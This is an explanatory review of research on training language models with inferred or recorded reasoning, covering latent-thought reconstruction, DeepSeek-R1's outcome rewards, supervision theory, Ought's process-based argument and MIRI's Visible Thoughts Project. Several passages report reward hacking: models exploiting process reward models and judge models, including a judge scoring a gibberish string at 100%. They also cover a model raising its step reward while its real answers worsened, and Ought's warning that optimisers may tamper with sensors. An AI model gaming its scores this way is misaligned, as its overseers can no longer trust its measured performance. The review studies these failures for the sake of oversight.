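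A language model, Qwen3-30B, simulated a small team of programmers. A main agent saw the entire repository, wrote a description of the task and planned the order of the files. For each file, a sub-agent then made a plan, read any other files it needed and wrote the code. In the paper's example, the project is a calculator with one file for arithmetic and another that runs a demonstration. The main agent reasons that the arithmetic file must come first because the demonstration needs it. The sub-agent writing the demonstration then opens the arithmetic file, finds a function called `add` and writes code that uses it.

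Without guidance, the model might invent files or functions. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues guided the simulation with the real list of files, the links between them and the main parts of each file, all extracted from the real code. When an agent read a file, the researchers inserted its real contents, and when an agent wrote one, they replaced its attempt with the real code.

They then tried to improve the thoughts. The model proposed two alternatives to each one, and the team kept an alternative only if it lowered the perplexity of the real code, a measure of how hard the code is for a model to predict. Three rounds of this raised the sub-agents' average thinking from about 900 to 2,300 tokens per project. Unlike the weight that Ruan and colleagues use, this test depends only on p(X | Z). It does not penalise a thought for being implausible before the code existed, so nothing in the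 formula prevents a thought from revealing the code.

To test the data, the team continued training Llama-3-8B on 20 billion tokens. The mixture was the same for each model except for 12%, which was the raw repositories, the reconstructions, or the reconstructions with improved thoughts.

| Test | Raw repositories | Reconstructions | With improved thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
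| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Ruler (finding information in long texts), 64,000 tokens | 61.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 |
| APTBench (skills for software and research agents), average | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| APTBench, writing code fixes | 26.7 | 28.0 | 25.4 |
| APTBench, open-ended research planning | 16.1 | 13.4 | 10.4 |

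Most of the differences favour the reconstructions, but they are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain from 34.8 to 37.2 means four more problems solved. The largest loss is in open-ended planning, although the reconstructions contain many plans. Improving the thoughts so that they better predicted the code raised the HumanEval score but lowered the APTBench average.

The comparison was strict in that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. A reconstruction is about two and a half times as long as the raw code, so the reconstructions covered fewer projects.

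The reconstructions also leave out the mistakes and corrections that real development nearly always contains. Because the team replaced every attempt at a file with the final code, each file is right the first time. The student who drew the snowman typed `babyblue`, got an error and changed it, but a reconstruction by this method would start with `lightblue`. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested the value of plausible plans and explanations, but hardly tested the value of seeing mistakes and corrections.

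### Rebuilding scientific papers

In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (August 2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to 1.8 million scientific papers. From each finished paper, a model generated a request to write it, an overall plan, some deliberation before each section and a review before the abstract. The sections and abstract kept their original wording, but the abstract moved to the end. This turned about 30 billion tokens of papers into almost 60 billion.

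They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30 billion tokens of these reconstructions mixed with 20 billion tokens of general web text. One control replaced the reconstructions with the plain text of the papers, and another used 50 billion tokens of web text alone. All the models then received the same fine-tuning on writing tasks. Language models graded their outputs on four writing benchmarks.

| Continued pre-training | Score from GPT-5.5 | Average of three judges |
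|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| General web text | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Plain papers | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Papers reconstructed by a 4-billion-parameter model | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| Papers reconstructed by a 9-billion-parameter model | 53.5 | 56.3 |
| Papers reconstructed by a 27-billion-parameter model | 53.6 | 56.8 |

Training on any of the three sets of reconstructions improved scores, whichever model was the judge, while training on plain papers barely helped. The gains were largest on academic writing. On a benchmark for writing texts of a set length, none of the three sets did better than fine-tuning alone. No human graded the writing, so it isn't clear that readers would notice the difference.

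The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Average scores on five reasoning benchmarks ranged from 45.7 to 46.8 with the reconstructions, against 46.3 with fine-tuning alone. This suggests that training on reconstructed writing did little harm to reasoning. Xu and colleagues didn't report these scores for the plain-paper model, so the results don't show that the reconstructions improved reasoning more than the papers themselves would have.

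### Where the gains come from

A sceptic can explain many of these results without assuming that a model has recovered anybody's thinking. The model that writes the thoughts was usually trained on far more text than the model that learns from them, so it may just be passing on its knowledge. Producing the thoughts also takes computation, which a comparison of training tokens doesn't count. Wang and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of processor time to produce theirs.

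All the teams used training on the same source text without thoughts as a control, but this cannot rule out the transfer of knowledge from the teacher. A better control is to have the same teacher write something else about the same text. Another is to have the model learn from its own thoughts.

| Study | Control with other text by the same teacher | Test of the model's own thoughts |
|---|---|---|
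| Ruan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, after a start from GPT-4o-mini |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No |

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) also compared additions written by a single teacher. They trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of ordinary web text and had Llama 3.1 8B write 32 additions to each document. Adding paraphrases was as good as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the paraphrases of a document to the original, to make one very long document, raised this to 1.64. Inserting thoughts between the parts of the original instead raised it to 1.80. Thoughts helped most, but most of the benefit was available without them. Some of their advantage also came from letting the model train for about five times as many steps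 before it began to overfit, or memorise its training data at the expense of its performance on new text.

Ruan and colleagues found something similar when they separated the thoughts from the chunks of text they explained and mixed them with unrelated text. The model still scored 22.4% on MATH, only three points below the full method, but its GSM8K score dropped from 33.6% to 20.2%. Much of the gain on MATH's competition problems therefore came from training on a lot of clear mathematical reasoning, even when separated from the text it explained. The link between a thought and its text mattered more for GSM8K's word problems.

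The evidence on whether stronger teachers help more is mixed. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism*, found that raw scientific text gave negligible gains in continued pre-training. Having a model spell out the reasoning, explain terms and add analogies raised the average score by 0.98 points, and using a stronger teacher instead of a weaker one added another 0.52, as one would expect if the teacher's knowledge mattered. But Wang and colleagues got better results on most tests with thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model than with thoughts from a 7-billion-parameter one, and the smallest of the three models that Xu and colleagues used gave the best writing scores. Kim and colleagues also found that a student five times larger gained more from the same teacher's additions, whereas the gains should have shrunk if they came only from the gap between teacher and student.

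The loop that Ruan and colleagues built is the best answer to the objection about teachers. GPT-4o-mini contributed only to the starting model, so its knowledge cannot easily explain why later rounds improved on earlier ones. The models in the loop also beat a model that trained on raw text for the same total number of tokens. That comparison controls for the amount of training, but not for the compute used to write four candidate thoughts for every chunk.

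*RLP* (2025) describes a method that needs no outside teacher. The model writes a short chain of thought before predicting a token, and a slowly updated copy of the model predicts the same token without thinking. The reward is the model's log-probability for the token that came next in the text, minus the copy's. If thinking raises the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4. If the thought doesn't help, the reward is zero or negative, so the model can learn from ordinary text which of its thoughts are useful.

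Together, these controls make it unlikely that the gains are only a transfer of knowledge from a stronger model. But the models that improved were fairly small. Ruan and colleagues, for example, tested their loop only on a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

### Whether the inferred thoughts are the real ones

A thought that helps predict a text may not be the one its author had. Suppose a text gives only the result 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 = 20. One person may have added from left to right, passing through 11 and 18. Another may have noticed that 8 + 2 and 3 + 7 both make 10. Each route predicts the answer perfectly, so p(X | Z) is the same for both, and more sums without working, however many, would not show which route people used. The choice then depends on p(Z), the probability the model assigns to each route before taking the text into account. Even with unlimited candidates, the loop in Ruan and colleagues'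 method would only approach the thoughts that are probable under the model, given the text.

This is a particular problem for wrong turns. A thought about an hour wasted on the convex hull doesn't make the windmill proof easier to predict, so a method that selects thoughts for their predictive value is unlikely to keep it. Inference can recover the reasons for steps that remain in the finished text, but it is much less suited to recovering the failures that Gowers and Xiang and colleagues say are missing.

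Hindsight causes a related problem. *Recon* (2026), a method for modelling how individual people respond in conversation, gives a model a person's real response and has it write the thoughts that led there as if the response didn't exist yet. A prompt in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) tells the model to avoid the past tense and write thoughts that make the finished piece feel like their "inevitable product". These instructions can make an account sound like thinking in progress, but the model still works backwards from the finished text. Real authors work without knowing how their text will end, and they could usually have written something different.

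Xu and colleagues produced some unintended evidence on this point. They compared the deliberations that their three models had written for the same 10,000 papers and found that each model had its own style. The smallest often used words such as "imagine", the middle one "okay" and "wait", and the largest "however" and "ultimately". Because the papers were the same, these differences came from the models. Xu and colleagues state that the authors' actual deliberation remains unknown. Even recordings leave room for error. In *IRIS*, writers found places where a process inferred from their keystrokes didn't match what they remembered.

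Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, published in July, show that a hidden variable can fail in two ways. They wanted to split a trained model into a part that chooses a strategy, z, for a question, x, and a part that writes the response, y, using that strategy. The usual training objective rewards the combined system for predicting responses well. But the original model already does that without any strategy variable, so the new system can reach the best possible score by ignoring z:

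g(y | x, z) = p(y | x) for every z

Here g is the part that writes the response and p is the original model. In their experiments, standard training often preserved the model's responses while leaving z unused.

The other failure is that z may record the wording or layout of a response, which also helps to predict it, rather than how the problem was solved. A system can therefore predict text well, and even use its hidden variable, without having found the strategy.

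Altabaa and Lafferty's remedy gives more weight to tokens that the original model finds hard to predict, because these often reveal the choice of strategy. In a worked sum, the first step may show whether someone is adding from left to right, and most of the later steps follow from that. They tested the remedy on six kinds of artificial task whose possible strategies they knew, including sorting, addition and finding a path through a grid. To check that z had a stable meaning, they reused its value from one problem on a related one and looked at whether the strategy stayed the same. The new objective did much better than standard training, while giving more weight to easy tokens instead made the results worse.

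Their check requires knowing the true strategies, and nobody knows them for most articles and proofs. It also requires responses that include the steps, so it wouldn't distinguish between two strategies when the response is only "20".

A model is less likely to ignore latent thoughts written in words than an abstract variable. When Ruan and colleagues made their model reason in ordinary text instead of the special format for latent thoughts, its MATH score fell from 25.4% to 20.3%, so it had learned to rely on that format. This control doesn't test whether the author had the same thoughts, and a model can make good use of a thought that the author never had.

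That may not matter to someone who only wants a more capable model, since a clear explanation can teach more than an accurate record of confusion. But it matters a great deal for the claim that inference can replace records of human work. Testing this claim would require comparing a reconstruction with a recording of the same piece of work, and none of these studies of latent thoughts, repositories or papers does so. Ross and colleagues did compare real and synthetic edit traces, but for programs written by students.

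## The view that rewarding correct results makes human process records unnecessary

A model that can practise on problems with known answers may not need a recording or reconstruction of the human process missing from finished text. It can try many approaches, and training can make the successful ones more likely. People who hold this view add that the resulting way of working may suit a neural network better than a human one would.

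*DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek-AI (2025), makes the best-known case for this view. The team accepted part of the complaint about finished text, that human-written solutions often leave out the points where the solver reflects and checks. But they didn't try to supply those steps, because they thought a model trained to copy human reasoning could not surpass its examples and might never find a better approach that no human would take.

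### How R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero is the variant that DeepSeek trained without human reasoning examples. The team took a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters and went straight to reinforcement learning. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with the reasoning first and the answer after it.
2. Fixed rules scored each attempt. In mathematics they compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming they ran tests. Attempts also earned a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers, but nothing scored what the reasoning said.
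3. The software compared each reward, rᵢ, with the others for the same question: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training raised the probability of every token in attempts with a positive A, called the advantage, and lowered it in the others. Further terms in the formula discouraged large changes.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the earlier fraction problem reach the right answer, 14. Without the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

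Over 10,400 rounds, the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The reasoning also grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. In one example, it squared both sides of √(a − √(a + x)) = x twice, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation, although nobody had shown it a solution with such a reversal during this training.

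R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. The DeepSeek team therefore began training the released model, R1, by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of conversational, more human-sounding reasoning. This gave an AIME score of only 59.0%, which the team attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly less effective, which modestly supports the idea that a model works better in its own way.

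These results show that a model can get very good at competition problems without keystroke logs, drafts or spoken thoughts. They don't show whether such records would have helped, because R1-Zero wasn't compared with a model trained on them.

### Why DeepSeek did not score the steps

The DeepSeek team also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, a "step" in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model under training learns to exploit the scoring model (reward hacking), so the scoring model needs retraining, which takes extra compute. The team still found process reward models good at picking the best of several answers and didn't claim that the method could never work.

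They had no more success with tree search, in which a model explores many partial solutions and a second network estimates which are promising. A text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has legal moves, and the second network was hard to train well. This casts some doubt on the proposal by Xiang and colleagues to produce the missing exploration largely with search.

Even error-free step scores can mislead. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to name a minimal set of features that was enough to support an answer, and an exact program scored its work. The reward gave more weight to including necessary features than to leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%, while the reward rose slightly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the general condition that step rewards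 are safe only if the actions that maximize their total over the whole task are also best for the final outcome.

### Standard practice in 2026

R1's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but its method has become routine. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's next major model outperformed all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new training algorithms. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on text the student model has written. They credited essentially all of the gains to making their synthetic tasks and practice environments more numerous, more varied and easier to check.

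Other developers give similar reasons for preferring checkable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training problems all had answers that a program could check, so it needed no separate reward model, which might have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program also gives the same answer the same score every time and uses very little compute.

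The usual recipe combines trial and error with imitation and feedback from other models, but developers can get the material for all three stages without recording anyone at work.

### What outcome labels cost in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions only a limited amount of information is lost by scoring a solution once at the end instead of at each step. They consider a fixed collection of n past attempts, each with H steps (H is called the horizon). At step h the solver is in state sₕ, takes action aₕ and earns reward r(sₕ, aₕ). Process data include every reward, while outcome data include only the total, R = Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ).

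Their method finds the step rewards whose totals best fit the recorded ones, then uses them as if somebody had observed them. Suppose we use these estimates to predict the average total reward of a new policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, or how well the past attempts represent what the new policy does:

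C = max over all steps of [how often π takes action a in state s] / [how often the past attempts did]

The theorem is useful only if C is reasonably small. For example, a route might have 20 junctions, each offering two roads that meet again at the next junction. If past drivers chose at random and the new policy always turns left, it takes each left-hand road twice as often as they did, so C is 2. A cruder analysis would compare whole routes, and the new policy takes its route about a million times (2²⁰) as often as they did. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's main achievement was to show that the smaller ratio is enough even when only the totals are known.

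They conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", so the extra data may grow as a power of the number of steps, H, but not exponentially. In their bound, keeping the error constant requires the number of attempts, n, to grow as H³, so doubling the length of the solutions could mean collecting eight times as many attempts. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later found that learning a good policy in this setting requires exactly one extra factor of H, or roughly 20 times as many attempts for a 20-step task. Those extra attempts may be expensive to collect, even if the difference is considered small in theory.

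Applying the theorem to language models raises two problems. A driver at the tenth junction is in the same state whichever roads she took, but a model's state is normally all the text so far. By the last step, that state contains the whole solution, so the two coverage ratios become equal and C can be enormous. This also affects process supervision, so the comparison between the methods still holds, but neither has a useful guarantee.

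The other problem is that the theorem adds up the rewards for each step, but one false step makes a whole proof fail. Ren and Xie proved that when success requires every step to be right, the number of attempts needed can grow as 2ᴴ. For example, a lock might have 20 two-way switches and open only when all are correct. Someone who learns which switches were wrong after one random attempt can open it on the next. A record of a quarter of a million random attempts may not be enough to find the right setting if it shows only whether each attempt opened the lock.

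A learner that chooses its own attempts does not always avoid this kind of difficulty. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that are easy with feedback on each step but not with feedback on outcomes alone. For the narrower task of training a model to judge solutions, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20-step solutions and 21.7 for 100-step ones.

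R1-Zero's training avoided the worst form of the lock problem because the starting model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. Outcome rewards work well when successes are common enough to learn from, and pre-training makes them common.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues argued in September 2026 that outcome rewards can themselves teach a model about the process. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model to judge solutions. It reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels don't directly affect it.

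In one example, a solution claims that 0 raised to an enormous power is 1, because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The judge marks the step as invalid because it applies the rule backwards, and predicts that the answer is wrong. The verdict is correct, so training reinforces both the verdict and the careful checking that led to it.

Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, Z the judge's written thoughts, and B what the network has worked out before it starts to write. H( ) now stands for uncertainty in bits, and I( ) for the information that one thing gives about another:

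I(Z; Y | B) ≥ H(D | B) − H(error rate) − H(D | Y, B)

The thoughts must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess at first, the judge is usually right in the end, and the step labels nearly settle the outcome. For example, suppose the initial uncertainty about the outcome is 0.9 bits, the judge errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The thoughts then carry at least 0.33 bits about the steps. The guarantee is at most one bit, because the outcome is only right or wrong, while finding one bad step among 20 equally likely ones takes more than four bits. The theorem therefore makes the idea plausible, but the experiments have to show whether it works.

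In the main test, ProcessBench, a model must find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or say that there isn't one. Training on only 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. A model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but it was built on an older model, so that comparison favours the new method. In a better control, the judge gave labels without writing out its thoughts. Training then improved the step labels by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points when the same starting model wrote out its thoughts.

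Fan and colleagues name four conditions under which the effect should weaken:

- The judge can guess the outcome without examining the steps.
- Training fails to make its verdicts more accurate.
- The steps don't largely determine the outcome.
- The judge is too weak to reason reliably step by step.

They found signs of several of these. On tasks where software agents search for information or use tools, average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and one model got worse on one of the four tests. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, even if none of its steps was clearly wrong. With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts improved quickly, but step labels improved only briefly before getting worse, apparently because the model had found a shortcut. A version that had first learned from R1's reasoning did not have this problem.

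These results weaken the case for paying people to mark steps in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about the value of records of human work, because checking a finished windmill proof doesn't require knowing why someone would first try the convex hull.

### Learning from another model's traces

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate text written by another, the teacher. The DeepSeek team compared it with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning gave a score of 47.0% on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning a model of the same size on R1's outputs gave 72.6%. Examples of long reasoning are therefore very useful to a smaller model, but a model can write them. The comparison did not test whether human-written examples would teach more.

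The examples don't even have to reach the right answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (October 2026), Yu, Liang and colleagues had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained separate student models on the 22,222 solutions with correct answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained on solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on solutions with correct answers, and kept 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained model. The two groups' average scores on general knowledge, science and programming were also within about a point of each other.

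Yu and colleagues tested student models on the same problems they had been trained on. Accuracy rose by 21.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on wrong solutions and by 23.3 points for one trained on correct solutions. If the first model had simply memorised its examples, it should have learned the wrong answers. Variety in the problems also mattered little, since 500 problems worked about as well as 16,000 when the total number of solutions was held roughly constant.

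They conclude that students mainly learn how to organise what they already know into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion by deliberately altering the examples. Changed digits and wrong answers had little effect on students' performance, but inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps made it much worse.

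A solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly correct steps, so these studies don't show that models can learn reasoning from nonsense. The wrong solutions also probably came more often from harder problems, which may have partly offset the harm from their errors. Still, if the result also holds for human work, a record of a coherent failed attempt could be worth keeping.

### Tasks without a checkable result

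No program can score an essay the way it scores a sum. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, repeated much of DeepSeek's approach and had to remove proofs, conceptual questions and open-ended questions from their training data because they couldn't reliably verify the answers. Proof checkers have since reduced this problem in mathematics. Yates reports, for example, that Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as code for a proof checker. But they don't help with writing, or with deciding which research idea is worth another week of work.

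For such tasks, developers often use another model as the judge. The DeepSeek team used one for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training longer with it encouraged reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable signal, the team went back to human-made examples.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described an extreme case in Patel's 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A judge model suddenly began giving perfect marks to the mathematics of a model in training. The solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was new to the judge and happened to score 100%. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expected the new judge to have other weaknesses.

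Long projects are hard to train on even when someone can eventually judge the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, reports that training on such projects tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify. Human process records are therefore most likely to help with writing and research.

### Credit for bad steps

Karpathy's other complaint was that outcome rewards treat every part of a successful attempt as good. A model may try several wrong approaches before it finds the answer, and training then makes all of them more likely. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single number. A person who had solved the problem would look back and decide which parts had gone well.

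Comparing many attempts corrects some of this. Suppose that, in the example with 4 correct attempts out of 16, a useless detour appears in one correct attempt and three wrong ones. Its total advantage is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it. But if the detour happens to appear in two correct attempts and two wrong ones, training will reinforce it. More attempts reduce this noise but require more computation.

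In the interview with Patel, Karpathy said that earlier methods were much worse and that reinforcement learning can find solutions no human would think of. He didn't conclude that developers should go back to copying people. He also thought that scoring partial solutions automatically was hard, for much the same reasons as DeepSeek. He complained that reinforcement learning wastes information, but this doesn't show that records of human work would solve the problem.

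### What the starting model already knew

R1-Zero's training excluded human reasoning examples only in its last stage. Its starting model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. The DeepSeek team acknowledged that this text contained a significant amount of written reasoning, which let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. The text also included web pages with answers by OpenAI's models.

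To test whether R1-Zero had merely picked up habits from earlier reasoning models, the team repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before any of those models. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version, so the improvement didn't require copying other reasoning models. But Qwen2-Math-7B had learned from mathematics written by humans, so the test doesn't show that a model could make these gains without such material.

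Chen and colleagues found that pre-trained models could already perform individual actions such as checking a result or reconsidering a step. In their account, reinforcement learning activates these abilities and combines them into longer reasoning. If so, the forum posts and worked solutions in ordinary training data may already have supplied some of the human process records that rewarding correct results appeared to make unnecessary.

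At OpenAI, before capable language models existed, Karpathy worked on an agent that lacked that preparation. It was supposed to learn to use web pages by keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that an agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it doesn't learn. Developers now train such agents on top of language models. The success of outcome rewards is therefore evidence that developers don't need to collect additional process records for checkable tasks, but it isn't evidence against the value of the human reasoning that models have already absorbed.

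## The view that reasoning should be visible so that people can check it

Rewarding correct results works only if someone can check the results soon enough to use them in training. Nobody can do this for a thirty-year forecast. The alternative is to judge the reasoning behind the forecast, which people must be able to read. Supporters of this view want visible reasoning mainly for oversight, so they would want it even if it did not improve a model's test scores.

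### Ought's spectrum

Ought made this argument in 2022, before developers trained models to reason at length. It described a spectrum of systems, with outcome-based systems at one end. In these, training adjusts every part to improve a single final measure. One example is MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. Like a model of the world, one of its components takes a state of the game and a move and returns the next state. These "states" needn't match anything a player would recognise, because training adjusts all of MuZero's components together to earn more reward.

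Process-based systems are at the other end. People choose the parts of these systems because they understand what each one does. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules, although they had no record of similar telescopes.

Most systems fall somewhere between. One of Ought's examples is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring:

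| Position on the spectrum | How the adviser learns |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | It learns to make whichever decisions bring the highest returns |
| In between | It imitates decisions that people made in advance, and an opaque predictor of long-term results picks among those that look equally good |
| Process-based | It imitates decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges to be good in advance |

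Ought worked through a more detailed example about whether to take iron supplements. The process is to clarify the question, search for papers, put the same few questions to each study, discard any study that fails one of them, and summarise the rest. If no study survives, the searcher relaxes the question and starts again. Suppose the question is whether iron tablets reduce tiredness in women with low iron, and the search finds three studies (invented here):

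| Study | Similar question and people? | Randomised trial? | Low risk of bias? | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets against placebo in 200 women with low iron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survey of women who already take tablets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tablets against placebo in male athletes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the system concludes that tablets help, a reader can see that the conclusion depends on one trial and can challenge any entry in the table. An outcome-based system would need data on whether its users later felt less tired. Asking whether they liked the answer would be much easier, but people can like a wrong answer.

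### Ought's two claims

Ought argues that, in the short term, training on outcomes will tend to improve AI's persuasion faster than its long-range judgement. Developers can easily measure whether somebody kept watching a video or changed their mind in a short conversation, but not the effects of a vaccine or an AI policy over decades. Ought's remedy is factored cognition, dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own and then collecting human demonstrations or feedback for each. A model can also learn to do the dividing, since that is itself a task.

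Ought argues that, in the long term, outcome measures become dangerous as systems become more capable. Such measures track whether things seem good, which can differ from whether they are good. A strong enough optimiser will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that raises its score more easily than doing the job. Ought thinks this failure is less likely if people understand the role of every part of the system.

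Both claims assume that good small steps add up to good work. A reviewer could correctly answer every question about the iron studies and still miss that the researchers never published the trials that failed. A model can also learn to game the scores for its steps, as the DeepSeek team warned. Ought can reply that a short step is easier to check than a thirty-year plan. That is plausible, but the essay reports no experiment that tests it.

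Ought also worried that process-based systems would lose out to systems trained as a whole to improve a single measure. Such training nearly always improves the measure, but it soon changes what the parts do, so that nobody can interpret them separately. Computer vision and language processing had both begun with structured systems and abandoned them because training the whole system worked better. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might prevent this by rejecting any change that raised its scores but made a part's role less clear. A reader of the essay asked why the people running such a system would include that rule when they were under pressure to get better results. Ought conceded that its account applied only to individual systems and required a fairly clear line between parts with an understandable role and parts without one.

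In 2022 Ought said that process-based systems were ahead because most software used little machine learning. Since then, outcome rewards have become routine in training models to reason.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had already tried to collect human thoughts for much the same purpose. It announced the Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021, after a private attempt that year had gone too slowly. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make the model easier to understand. It thought this might also make the model more capable, but that wasn't the aim.

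Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that rely on AI having human-readable thoughts. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted evidence on whether a model could be made to work through such thoughts. They chose interactive fiction because models were already good at writing English paragraphs, and because an introspective author can often explain why a story should continue a certain way.

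In this kind of fiction, a "dungeon master" describes a scene, a player types what their character does, and the dungeon master continues the story. MIRI called a complete story a run and each round a step. Its guide for writers divided each step into six parts. The example below condenses a step from the announcement. Zombies are attacking a school of magic, and the player's character, "Prota", has just heard a shout.

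| Part of the step | Example |
|---|---|
| Thoughts before the prompt | Morven, a fire mage, is shouting because she has found a zombie. Prota's roommate Lior knows her voice but not about the zombie, so he will worry about fire. |
| Prompt, which the player sees | Lior says it sounded like Morven and hopes the Academy isn't about to burn down. |
| Thoughts after the prompt | None |
| Player's action | Suggests going to look, if it isn't too dangerous |
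| Thoughts after the action | Prota is talking to Lior. |
| Outcome | The dungeon master retells the action as part of the story. |

Some thoughts, called "Watsonian", concerned the logic of the fictional world, such as what Lior knows. Others, called "Doylist", concerned how the story was constructed, for example that the shout is there to introduce the plot. The names come from Dr Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. Writers also marked facts to remember later, and could record moments when the dungeon master had run out of ideas and needed to back up. A few of those moments would have been false starts of the kind that finished stories leave out.

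### The planned experiment and what became of it

MIRI planned to retrain a large model such as GPT-3 in two modes. One would predict the next thoughts from the story so far, and the other would predict the next prompt from the story and those thoughts:

P(zₜ | hₜ) and P(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here hₜ is the history (including earlier thoughts), zₜ is the new thoughts, and xₜ is the new prompt. Ruan and colleagues later split text into thoughts and writing in the same way, but they used a model to infer the thoughts, whereas MIRI wanted people to write them.

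The experiment would have succeeded if an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was going, and sometimes explain why things had happened in it. Success also required that operators could edit a thought and get a correspondingly different story. For instance, if they changed Morven from a fire mage to an ice mage, Lior should stop worrying about fire.

MIRI estimated that each step would have about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of prompt, so a run of 1,000 steps would be 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months. It guessed that the experiment needed about 100 runs, or 30 million words and 20 author-years. That is a lot of writing to commission, but at a typical 1.3 tokens per word it is only about 40 million tokens, and the pre-training mix for Olmo 3 was roughly 150,000 times as large.

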